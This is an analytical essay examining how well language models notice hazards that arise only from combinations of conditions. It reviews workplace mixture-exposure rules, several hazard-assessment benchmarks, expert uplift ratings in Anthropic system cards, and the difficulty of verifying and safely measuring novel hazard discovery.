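Esvelt's experiment depended on a conclusion that a group of experts knew but that was absent from everything the models had read. This stopped being true when the report became public in December 2024. Scientists and policy analysts have since explained the danger many times. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, summarises the warning at the start. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main concerns for American policymakers.

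A current model that explains the danger may be recalling these documents, and if it has web search it can look them up during the test. Even a near-perfect score would therefore be almost no evidence that the model could have worked out the danger itself. Researchers could repeat the test on the 2024 models with a larger group of people, but the results would apply only to obsolete systems, and biologists who have not heard the warning are now much harder to find. Testing a newer model in the same way requires a different finding that experts have established but not published. Esvelt had such a finding only because he had spent years helping to produce it.

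## Do models notice danger that comes only from a combination?

Researchers can test models more fully on ordinary safety problems than they could on mirror life. They can write new cases whenever the old ones become known, and they can publish the questions, answers and scores, because a set of air readings or a drawing of a water system would barely help an attacker. These tests can show whether a model notices that several tolerable conditions are dangerous together, a skill needed to find any cross-domain hazard. But experts usually know the right answers already, so the tests are much weaker evidence of whether a model would notice a combination that nobody has described.

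### The rule for mixed exposures

US workplace regulations set limits for a long list of airborne substances, mostly as averages over an eight-hour shift. A worker who breathes several of them at once may come to harm even if each one stays within its limit. For this reason the Code of Federal Regulations' *Air contaminants* (2016) includes a formula for mixtures. The employer divides the concentration of each substance by its limit and adds the results:

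*E* = *C*₁/*L*₁ + *C*₂/*L*₂ + … + *C*ₙ/*L*ₙ

Here *C* is the concentration of a substance, *L* is its limit, and the total, *E*, must not exceed 1.

Suppose the air in a workshop contains three solvents. One is at 500 parts per million (ppm) against a limit of 1,000, another at 90 against 200, and the last at 40 against 200. None exceeds half its limit, but the mixture breaks the rule because 500/1000 + 90/200 + 40/200 = 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.15, which is above the allowed total of 1. The regulation's own example is the same except that the second substance is at 45 ppm, which gives an acceptable total of 0.925. Someone who checked the substances one at a time would pass both mixtures.

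Adding the fractions makes sense only for substances with similar effects on the body. Two solvents that both dull the nervous system can add to each other's effect, whereas a substance that irritates the eyes and one that slowly damages the liver may not. The federal formula doesn't mention this condition. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to safety citations, addressed it in *Senco Products, Inc* (1982). The government had cited Senco in 1979, alleging that several employees were breathing a mixture of three solvents above the combined limit. The commission traced the formula to guidance from a professional body, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which made an exception for substances with independent effects. It held that the government could not apply the formula to such substances, and it sent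 the case back because nothing in the record showed whether the effects of these three were additive.

Later versions of the rule are clearer. According to *Methods Used or Proposed by Other Agencies*, ACGIH recommends adding the fractions for substances that act on the same organ system. The Washington State Legislature limits its version to substances "with additive health effects". Judging a mixture correctly therefore takes some toxicology as well as arithmetic, so mixtures are a small, well-understood example of a hazard that nobody can see by looking at one part.

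People can also miss danger that comes only from a combination. The commission's chairman dissented in the Senco case, partly because he thought a reasonable employer would have read the original standard as applying only when an individual limit was exceeded.

### Five models and 60 sets of readings

Iqbal (2026) tested whether models warn about danger that comes only from a combination of conditions in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*. Iqbal wrote 60 scenarios, each giving readings from sensors in a building and a safety limit for every sensor. The sensors covered four air pollutants, temperature, humidity, noise and vibration. In 20 scenarios, several readings were high but all were below their limits. In another 20, a single reading was over its limit, by 1 to 400 per cent. The other 20 tested whether models could tell one kind of hazard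 from another, such as a hot room from a fire, and included some safe rooms.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one model each from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Each model received every scenario three times as a table and three times as prose, for 1,800 calls in total. It had to compare each reading with its limit, decide whether precautions were needed, and recommend what to do.

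The models almost always identified a single reading that was too high, scoring between 0.975 and 1.000 on the comparison with the limits. They scored between 0.000 and 0.208 on whether precautions were necessary when the danger came only from a combination.

One of the combined cases had carbon monoxide at 56 ppm against a limit of 70, carbon dioxide at 1,640 ppm against 2,000, fine particles at 44 micrograms per cubic metre against 55, and volatile organic compounds at 810 parts per billion against 1,000. Each reading was about 80 per cent of its limit, and the four fractions add up to 3.23. Iqbal found that the models typically went through the readings, called each one safe and concluded that the room was safe. The emergency planners at Crosby had made a similar mistake.

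### How far to trust the scores

The contrast between near-perfect and near-zero scores is misleading because the near-perfect scores are for questions about comparing a reading with a limit, while the near-zero scores are for questions about whether to take precautions. The table below gives Iqbal's results, out of 1, for the same questions in both kinds of scenario.

| Model | Precautions needed: combined readings | Precautions needed: single breach | Right actions: combined readings | Right actions: single breach |
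|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.008 | 0.242 | 0.000 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.769 |
| DeepSeek | 0.208 | 0.217 | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Kimi | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.076 |

Every model did worse on combined readings, but often only slightly. On whether precautions were necessary, DeepSeek scored almost the same in both cases (0.208 against 0.217 over 20 pairs of scenarios). Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with Iqbal's report of a statistically significant gap for all five models on every question.

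The automatic scorer is the most likely reason for the low scores on single breaches. It gave full marks only if an answer combined the verdict with a reason involving the sensors, so models lost credit for putting the two in separate sentences. Iqbal therefore treats these scores as lower bounds. The scorer also seems to have overlooked many correct verdicts. Gemini scored 0.017 on whether a single breach called for precautions but 0.769 on recommending the right ones, which would make little sense otherwise.

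The scores for the combined cases contain a similar contradiction. Every reading was within its limit, and Iqbal found on inspection that the models' answers stated this. Yet the answers scored between 0.000 and 0.292 for comparing the readings with the limits. An earlier version of the scorer scored Gemini too highly, because Gemini usually repeated the question before answering and the scorer counted words in the question as part of the answer. Correcting this lowered Gemini's score on the comparison from 1.000 to 0.000. Iqbal checked 30 answers by hand and reports that the scores matched human judgement every time, but that does not explain why correct statements scored so low.

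DeepSeek's score of 0.592 for recommended actions also conflicts with Iqbal's statement that all the models consistently gave no precautionary warning. If that score is right, DeepSeek often suggested a suitable response, such as ventilating the room, even when no single limit had been exceeded.

Two of the limits do not match the sources Iqbal gives for them. Iqbal attributes the 70 ppm limit for carbon monoxide to a list of concentrations that are immediately dangerous to life or health, but the figure in *Immediately Dangerous To Life or Health (IDLH) Values*, from the US government's workplace safety research institute (NIOSH), is 1,200 ppm. The legal limit for an eight-hour shift is 50 ppm, so the 56 ppm in the example above would exceed it on its own if it lasted the whole shift. For fine particles, Iqbal cites the World Health Organization's 2021 guidelines for a limit of 55 micrograms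 per cubic metre, but WHO (2021) recommends no more than 15 as a daily average and 5 as an annual one. By those standards, two of the readings in the example are too high on their own, so it does not test whether a model can notice a danger that comes only from the combination.

It is also unclear whether the fractions should be added, because carbon monoxide reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen, while fine particles mainly harm the lungs and circulation in other ways. No formula exists for scenarios that mix pollutants with heat or noise, so Iqbal relied on the general principle that several simultaneous stresses justify caution. Iqbal recommends that a certified industrial hygienist check the answers.

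Other features of the design may have made the models look worse. The prompt began by asking about each sensor, which may have encouraged the models to judge the readings one by one. The scenarios were invented snapshots, without the history that a real monitoring system would have. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and the Llama model is also very small. Iqbal warns against applying the results to language models in general.

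The benchmark still gives some reason to worry, mainly because of what Iqbal saw in the answers. A model given the readings and limits may assume that everything is safe because each reading is within its limit. Where a formula exists, Iqbal suggests preventing this with a few lines of ordinary software that add the fractions. A model's broad knowledge would be more useful for deciding whether substances have similar effects, or for noticing an interaction that no formula covers, but the benchmark doesn't measure either ability separately.

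### Noticing a hazard without a question about it

Iqbal's prompt asked whether the situation called for precautions, but an assistant helping to plan a job may never get that question. *Physical Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a pilot study, proposes a benchmark for whether models mention a physical hazard without being asked. It presents its comparison of models as a demonstration of the method, not as a ranking.

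A model may also recognise a hazard without acting on it. Torres-Fonseca's *SafetyALFRED* tested eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families on six kinds of kitchen hazard. The models were significantly better at identifying hazards when questioned than at planning actions that reduced the danger. A high score on questions about hazards may therefore overstate how much a model would help someone who had not thought to ask.

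A model can miss an important hazard even when asked about hazards directly. One example in *LabSafety Bench* (2024), a set of laboratory safety tests, describes a technician mixing chemicals that release toxic gases, with cardboard boxes stacked nearby. Asked for the most common hazard, the model mentions a chemical spill and a blocked escape route but not the gas. The answer seems complete, so a user might not look for other hazards.

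### Models and engineers' hazard lists

In tests based on engineering methods, the model receives a description or drawing of a system, which gives it more information than a row of sensor readings. The researchers then compare its list of hazards with one made by engineers.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to use ChatGPT for STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands in a control system. They chose automatic emergency brakes for cars and a system that adjusts electricity demand, because experts had already published analyses of both. They tried three approaches. In the simplest, they named the system and the method once and let ChatGPT do the rest. In another, they gave it an instruction for each step without checking the previous answer. In the most demanding, human experts checked each answer and used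 their own knowledge to write the next question.

With a single request, ChatGPT found some unsafe commands that were not in the published analyses but missed others that were. With repeated instructions, it found everything on the experts' lists and more. Its lists were longest and best when experts also reviewed its answers along the way, though this took the most time and skill. Two independent teams of experts helped validate the results.

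ChatGPT added items to the experts' lists, but this is weak evidence that it found dangers the experts had missed. The published analysis of the brakes lists only four ways the command to brake can be unsafe, and these are little more than STPA's four standard categories applied to braking. Anyone could produce a longer list by describing particular circumstances in more detail, without necessarily thinking of anything that would surprise the original analysts. ChatGPT may also have seen both analyses in its training data, which would have helped it match them.

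Qi and colleagues also tried three styles of prompt on 38 commands from the electricity system, and found that the wording affected quantity and quality in opposite directions. A template that followed the structure of STPA raised the proportion of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with no template. But it led to an average of 1.5 fewer correctly identified unsafe commands per control action than a general-purpose template did. Someone looking for an overlooked hazard might reasonably prefer a longer list, even if it contains more mistakes.

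Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same drawing of pipes and instruments. Each model had to complete a HAZOP worksheet, which a team normally builds by working through deviations such as "no flow". The researchers compared the worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

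All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their accident scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets use so much standard vocabulary that a model can closely match an expert's worksheet while getting the causes and consequences wrong. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the validity rates in the study, about 6 to 13 scenarios in a list that long would be valid.

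The safeguards also lacked variety, as most were procedures for staff to follow. This matters for combined hazards because one event can make several procedures fail at once, just as a single event made the backups fail at Crosby.

The engineers argue against relying on broad knowledge largely because models lack the details of a particular plant. Here the models had the plant's drawing, and most of their scenarios were still invalid. They may have misread the drawing or reasoned badly about what it showed, and the validity score does not distinguish between the two. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are well behind current models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a model could do with the same drawing now.

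The similarity score could not give credit for hazards that the experts had missed, because it measures agreement with the experts' worksheet. A new hazard could have counted as valid, but the 19 to 37 per cent figure does not separate new scenarios from those the experts already had. The result is better evidence about the drawbacks of unsupervised use than about whether models can find new hazards.

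In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a sequence of prompts with worked examples to analyse a portable system for producing drinking water. They then asked experts on the system to review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Unlike an answer key, an expert reviewer can accept a sensible hazard that nobody had written down before. Fulford and colleagues mention no such hazard in their summary of the project, though, and they describe the model as support for the early stages of an engineer's work, to be used with caution.

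Producing a HAZOP worksheet is now easier than checking one. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) generated about 200 rows in 20 minutes. At five minutes per row, an engineer would need almost 17 hours to check them. Because few industrial worksheets are available as a reference, Liang and Sin relied on comparisons between workflows and on experts' opinions.

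### Judging a car's circumstances together

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with newer models. Its 3,000 cases come from safety work in the car industry and all concern one fault, in which a car produces driving force when it should not. A small unexpected push may be harmless on an empty road but serious near a pedestrian, so the cases vary the road, weather, visibility, traffic, speeds and distances.

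The models first had to describe what could go wrong and who might be hurt. They then rated how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and how easily the driver or others could avoid them. A standard table converts these three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the engineering requirements are. A model that understands the individual circumstances but misjudges their combined effect will often arrive at the wrong level.

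Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They gave every model three worked examples and tested it both with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning, for 18 combinations of model and prompt. They also wrote a simple program that estimated the three ratings from a few facts, such as whether a pedestrian was involved and how much the vehicles' speeds differed.

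The table below uses macro-F1. For each rating or level, this measure combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). It then averages across the levels, so rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| What the model had to judge | Simple program | Best model | Model set-ups that the program beat |
|---|---|---|---|
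| How often the situation arises | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity of injuries | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Ability to avoid harm | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Overall safety level | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 without written reasoning had the best score for the overall level, 0.261, and chose the right level in about 42 per cent of cases. The models did worst on people's ability to avoid harm, which depends most on how speed, distance, weather and reaction time interact. The simple program beat most of them on this measure.

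In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. At 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to cover that distance without braking, so the experts judged that people could usually avoid a collision. The model's answer focused on how bad a collision would be and gave the worst possible rating for how easily people could avoid one. That mistake alone raised the safety level by two steps.

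Written reasoning made the classifications worse on average. The models assigned 14.9 per cent of the cases that needed special safety measures to the lowest level, which requires only ordinary quality management, when they answered without written reasoning, and 41.0 per cent when they used it. Iqbal suggested step-by-step reasoning as one possible way to improve models' judgement of combined readings, but the car results are a reason to test that advice before relying on it.

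Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible accounts of a hazard but are weak at rating it. The accounts look weaker in the detailed scores than this conclusion implies. All nine models scored above 0.95 at identifying who was at risk when they did not write out their reasoning. But the best score was only 0.200 for whether the chain of events was sound and fitted the circumstances. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, marked each answer against the experts' text, and its marks agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers.

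Differences in detail may explain part of that low score. In an example of a poor answer, the experts place the car on a downhill road, while the model describes a straight road and leaves out the distance to the vehicle ahead. The scenario as printed gives that distance but doesn't mention a slope. A model can't combine facts it wasn't given, so an answer key that contains such facts will make its reasoning look worse than it is.

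Despite its size, the test also covers only one type of fault in one industry, and the models were told what the fault was. A model can assign the wrong safety level by overestimating the danger, as in the crossing example, so an error does not always mean that it missed a hazard. Even so, SAFARI is the best evidence here that newer models still have trouble weighing several circumstances together, because it uses real industrial cases and labels from engineers who agreed on about 90 per cent of them before settling the rest.

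### Hazards missing from the experts' list

SAFARI can't show whether a model found a danger that the engineers had missed, because it grades models against the engineers' own analysis. A model that described a real but unlisted danger would get no credit and might lose marks. The scores measure how well models reproduce expert judgement, which is useful to a car company that wants to save its engineers' time. To learn whether broad knowledge reveals what specialists overlook, somebody would have to examine the disagreements between models and engineers one by one.

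Qi and colleagues expect that a model with broad knowledge could point out risks that are well documented in general but that the analysts of a particular system forget or never learn about. The flood risk at Crosby was one of these. They expect a model to be less useful for a risk so new or so specific to one system that only the analysts could know about it, and neither the model nor the analysts could be expected to identify a risk unknown to both.

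*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding hazards in planned work, built by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The system compares a plan for hazardous work with 65,107 safety documents from Department of Energy sites, covering 1990 to 2024. It retrieves similar past events, uses GPT-4o to analyse them, and reports hazards and precautions that the plan may have left out. Experts can then correct its suggestions. The model can therefore draw on both records from many sites and a description of the actual job, while a general chatbot or a single planner would not normally have both.

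The evaluation by Das and colleagues did not establish whether the system finds hazards that planners miss. They had GPT-4 compare 20 of the system's reports with the original work plans and rate them out of 5. The reports averaged 5.0 for accuracy but only 3.0 each for completeness and relevance to the specific job. The researchers concluded that the system captured major hazards but missed some site-specific ones. GPT-4 had no independent list of the hazards that planners had overlooked, so it could not count how many of them the system found. The researchers plan to measure accuracy and agreement with experts.

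## Can anyone tell a real finding from a plausible mistake?

If a model reports a hazard that no engineer has listed, someone has to decide whether it is a discovery or an error. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and a specialist can usually check a hazard within one field. But when a claim joins several fields, each expert can check only part of it, and there may be no one qualified to check how the parts connect.

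Suppose a model had warned Arkema in 2016 that one flood could end all refrigeration at Crosby. A hydrologist could have checked how high the water might rise, a chemist how quickly the peroxides would warm up, and an electrical engineer at what depth the generators would fail. Each could have approved their own part without learning that the trailers meant as a last resort would also be flooded. Small doubts about each part of a claim also add up. If a claim has four parts, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 81 per cent.

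One expert can refute such a claim more easily than confirm it, because a single wrong step invalidates the argument. Esvelt and Relman relied on this when they took their fears about mirror life to one specialist after another, hoping somebody would find the flaw. But experts can also reject a sound argument, as most biologists would have done when they assumed mirror bacteria could not grow. A panel that gives every member a veto can therefore dismiss real hazards, just as a publication committee can block useful warnings.

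### What the expert panels saw

Anthropic asks specialists to test whether its models could help someone cause a chemical or biological catastrophe. The specialists also comment on how well the models combine fields, how original the results are, and who notices the mistakes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, includes ratings from more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and synthetic biologists. They rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and "fills gaps in adjacent domains". Two biology experts gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

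The model's breadth impressed the experts most. They said it could compress weeks of reading across disciplines into one session, and several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. Supporters of broad knowledge would hope for this, since they want to help users like a hydrologist who needs some chemistry. But one expert warned that people may get this impression partly because they have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. A virologist can feel as well informed after reading a mistaken paragraph on immunology as after reading a correct one. An immunologist would have to check the same answers to find out how much of the apparent help was real.

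Most of the complaints concerned judgement. The model chose complicated approaches over simple practical ones, stated speculative predictions as confidently as established facts, and tended to elaborate on flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. In a separate trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctoral training up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan with the model's help. Outside experts who graded the plans also found that the model tended to build on users' unworkable ideas, and they found technical gaps in even the best plans. This matters for a hazard search because a planner who suggests an impossible accident may get back several mostly accurate pages about it, which can make the mistake harder to see.

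In September 2026, Anthropic reported similar weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1. Biology experts again gave a median rating of 2. Both specialists and generalists found that the model rarely produced novel ideas and kept returning to the same design however they worded their requests. This is a more serious drawback in a search for overlooked hazards, which needs variety, than in routine research.

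The model's first plans were also optimistic, and its output included assurances that practical obstacles did not matter. It readily revised the plans when users objected. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who did not know how to challenge the recommendations caught fewer of these errors and carried them into their own work. Two years earlier, Esvelt had likewise seen biologists accept a model's false claim about mirror bacteria.

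A model's readiness to revise an answer helps only if the objection is right. If a manager wrongly insists that a plant's generators are safe from flooding, a model that gives way too easily will withdraw a correct warning.

Some of Anthropic's science fellows reported that Mythos 5.1 challenged weak ideas and helped them separate good options from bad ones, a skill that testers had found lacking in Mythos Preview. But the fellows needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

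These judgements come from small groups, and the experts did not always agree. Two of the three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. Each expert rated a scenario they had worked on with the model, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the disagreement. Most participants used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks some of the faults may be more pronounced in such versions.

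### The crop disease exercise

Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1 in a protective exercise with an organisation called Frontier Design Group. The exercise tested more directly whether a model's knowledge can make up for a user's lack of specialist training. Five biologists with doctoral training each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to write a complete research plan for making a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Two pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three included a general microbiologist. The same independent experts graded all five plans.

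The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure and received the highest mark for innovation. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

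The specialists were still modestly better at noticing small technical points and steering the model towards alternatives. In one case they noticed a trade-off, which the model had not flagged, that arises when several resistance genes act on connected biological pathways. This is a small example of the failure that matters most in a search for cross-domain hazards, because the problem came from how the genes acted together rather than from any one gene. The model failed to flag it even within plant biology, where it presumably had plenty of knowledge to draw on.

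The graders could not tell the plans apart. The generalists' plans may have been about as good, or the model may have given all five plans the same professional finish, which made the remaining differences hard to see. Growing a resistant crop would show which explanation is right, but nobody can do that in a two-day exercise.

The exercise was also too small to show a clear difference between the groups. Even if specialist training made no difference, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. In an earlier exercise of the same kind with Claude Mythos 5, two of the generalist teams produced better plans than every specialist team. A general microbiologist's field is also not very far from plant disease, so the results are encouraging for people who need to work in a neighbouring field but much weaker evidence about someone who has to combine flood maps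 with chemical storage.

### The next model, two months later

Anthropic released a successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's account of a new team exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 8.4 days.

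Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists in these viruses wrote the highest-rated one. The participants were judging how much they had managed to write, while the graders were judging whether it would work. The low scores may partly reflect a very hard task, but the gap between the participants' view and the graders' shows why users' enthusiasm is poor evidence that a finding is sound.

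Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the new model. It sometimes cited research with only a superficial connection to the problem, and it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. In a hazard search, these failures would produce false links between literatures that share little more than vocabulary and lead the model to present known dangers as discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computation but poorly calibrated about novelty and which technical details mattered.

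So similar complaints about novelty and judgement recurred in three models over seven months, although the models improved in other ways. Mowshowitz calls the latest gains modest. He expects someone to find a way around these failures eventually, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method will detect this in advance. The complaints apply to biology and similar subjects, not to everything the models do. Anthropic says that, before its release, the new model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In that task, the computer could reject every faulty step.

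### A million candidate links

Even a good checker will mostly pass on mistakes if real hazards are rare enough. The following figures are invented to show why.

Suppose a model proposes one million links between facts from different fields, and 100 of them are real hazards. A checker, which could be a person or another model, accepts 90 per cent of the real hazards and 1 per cent of the false links. It will pass 90 real hazards and 9,999 of the 999,900 false links, so only 90 of the 10,089 links it accepts will be real hazards.

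The checker judges 99 per cent of all the links correctly and has a recall of 90 per cent, but its precision is only 0.9 per cent, meaning that about one report in 112 describes a real hazard. A panel of experts spending one working day on each report would need about 40 years to review them all.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what would help most.

| Invented case | Real hazards passed | False alarms passed | Precision |
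|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Checker finds every real hazard | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Checker wrongly passes 0.01% of false links, not 1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Second checker, equally good and fully independent | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Original checker, but only 1,000 links, 10 of them real | 9 | about 10 | 48% |

Finding the last ten real hazards barely improves precision, but rejecting false links more reliably improves it greatly, as does starting from a list with a higher proportion of real hazards. This supports the safety engineers' preference for beginning with a description of one plant, since a search limited to equipment that exists should contain fewer absurd combinations. However, such a search may miss an important fact that is only distantly related to the plant.

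The second checker helps so much only because the example assumes its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, as would two experts who learned from the same textbooks. If half the false alarms were convincing enough to fool any checker, more than 5,000 would pass the second check, and precision would stay below 2 per cent.

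Nobody knows the true precision or recall for cross-domain hazards. Researchers can estimate precision by investigating a sample of reports, although each investigation may be slow. Recall is harder because it depends on hazards the checker rejected or no model proposed, and people may learn of those only after an accident.

### Why most new warnings fade

David Manheim, who has co-written work on laboratory accidents, made a related argument about warnings that experts already take seriously when he responded to the mirror life report in December 2024. The report raised his estimate of the danger from practically zero to about 10 per cent, but he still expected that estimate to fall eventually.

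He credited his reasoning to a talk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose someone whose estimates are accurate on average gives a new risk a 10 per cent chance of being real. Once all the facts are known, the estimate will rise to 100 per cent in one case out of ten and fall to zero in the other nine. Most speculative new risks should therefore look less serious over time, although an individual estimate may go up and down on the way.

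Manheim also compared mirror life with earlier scares, such as "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume the world. The mirror life report identified many uncertainties, and the danger would be severe only if several of them turned out badly. Manheim thought it fairly likely that scientists would either find the risk smaller than feared or discover a cheap way to reduce it.

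The nine falls and the one much larger rise balance out, so the average of the final estimates is still 10 per cent. The falls therefore don't show that 10 per cent was too high. Manheim wrote that people should expect newly identified risks to be "mostly overestimated", which is true only in the sense that most estimates will end up lower. Someone who cut every estimate in advance for this reason would underestimate the few risks that turned out to be real.

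His list of earlier scares included the hole in the ozone layer. Unlike grey goo, the hole was real, and it began to heal after governments phased out the chemicals that caused it. A disaster may not happen because people prevented it or because the danger never existed. A record of warnings that came to nothing is therefore a poor guide to precision unless somebody works out why each predicted disaster didn't happen.

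Manheim still agreed with the warning that mirror life was worth discussing and potentially stopping, because the harm could be enormous and the expected benefits seemed small. A 10 per cent chance can justify action when little is lost by acting. The case for acting is weaker for a plant manager who has thousands of reports, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real and each requiring an expensive repair.

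### Panels and automated judges

One remedy is to put experts from every relevant field on the same panel. The scientists who investigated mirror life did this, and it worked better than separate reviews would have because the panelists had to explain their assumptions to people who did not share them. But it took years and dozens of specialists, so nobody could repeat it for each of 10,089 reports.

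Experts also have preferences that may count against unusual findings. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study that invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The 6,749 who took part judged ideas that language models had derived from their own papers, rating how novel, feasible and likely to be true the ideas were and how much they would like to adopt them. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and gave more weight to whether an idea was probably true than to whether it was novel.

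These preferences are reasonable when choosing a next experiment, but on a safety panel they could lead a specialist to mark down a link to an unfamiliar subject. A panel may reject false alarms well and still miss many of the cross-domain hazards it was set up to find. Evans asked about research ideas, not dangers, so the preferences may not be as strong when lives are at stake.

Using a model as the judge would solve the shortage of experts' time. Gwern's proposed background search relies on a second model to pick out the few good connections. But Evans found that automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Giving the judges relevant papers or telling them to act as scientists helped very little.

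Training a model on the scientists' ratings worked better. Evans did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and it outperformed leading models by up to 27 per cent. It came close to the level of agreement among human peer reviewers. This shows that a model can learn expert taste, which could make a first round of sorting much cheaper. But it would probably also learn the preference for familiar ideas. And the ratings record what scientists thought of an idea before anyone had tested it, so a model that predicted them perfectly could still be wrong about whether the idea is true.

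The same study also found that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the suggestion that one thing has no effect on another, whereas people did so more freely. This weakness could lead to false alarms, because in the invented example "these two facts do not combine to make a hazard" is the right answer 999,900 times out of a million. Models may need explicit instructions to consider that answer. It might be best to have a checker make the strongest case against each link, but the panels' experience with Mythos 5.1 suggests that somebody must also judge whether the objection is any good.

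### Tools that analyse their own hazards

Tetteh and colleagues (2026) tried a more formal kind of self-checking. They observed that researchers use language models to draft safety analyses but rarely analyse the drafting tool. The tool can make up a safety standard, write a rule that nobody can verify, or leave no record of how a request led to a conclusion. Any of these faults could put a plausible mistake into an official safety document.

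The researchers built a tool for STPA, the method that traces losses back to unsafe commands, and used it to analyse AI-assisted safety tools in general. The analysis produced 29 principles, 21 for the tool and eight for governing its use. They linked each principle to the specific part of the program that enforces it, so a reviewer can see how the software is supposed to prevent a particular fault.

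They then tested whether models could recover these principles from the tool's design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, working together, recovered 18 of the 21 tool principles and all eight governance principles. A weaker pair recovered 12 tool principles and three governance principles. Analyzing a second tool, which other people had written, produced the same eight governance principles, so they are less likely to merely reflect the first tool's design.

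This is useful evidence that a capable model can find weaknesses in a described system, including one that produces safety analyses. But the test rewards agreement with principles the researchers already had, so it has the same limitation as a comparison with an engineer's hazard list. The test also concerns the tool's methods, and a tool could cite only genuine standards, record every step and write only verifiable rules, yet still base its analysis on a factual error about a chemical plant.

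Self-checking also does the least for users who lack the expertise to review an analysis, though they need it most. They may rely on the tool's own check, whose result depends heavily on the model they use. With the weaker pair, the output lacked five of the eight governance principles, and a user could discover this only by comparing it with a better list.

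## Can discovery be measured without helping an attacker?

To learn whether a model can discover a hazard, testers need a hazard that they know about and the model doesn't. If they publish it, later models will learn it from the internet and the test will stop working, but if they keep it secret, outsiders can't check the result. If somebody could cause the hazard on purpose, the test's answer key could also help an attacker do so.

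Researchers have tried or proposed four ways to measure discovery while limiting the help it gives an attacker. They can test a model on a finding that its discoverers are about to publish, or on a harmless or protective stand-in task that needs the same skill. They can test it on a known discovery or accident from the past, showing it only what people had written beforehand. Or they can test it in a secure setting on a secret known to a few experts.

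| Design | Could the model have read the answer? | Does success resemble discovery? | Cost of a leak | Can outsiders check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding held back until publication | Not before it appears | Closely, though testers choose the subject | Possibly high, but only until publication | Yes, afterwards |
| Stand-in task | Sometimes, but testers can write new tasks | Only if the skill carries over | Usually very low | Yes |
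| Replay of the past | Often | Partly, since testers usually supply the relevant pieces | Low for most past cases | Yes, if the documents are public |
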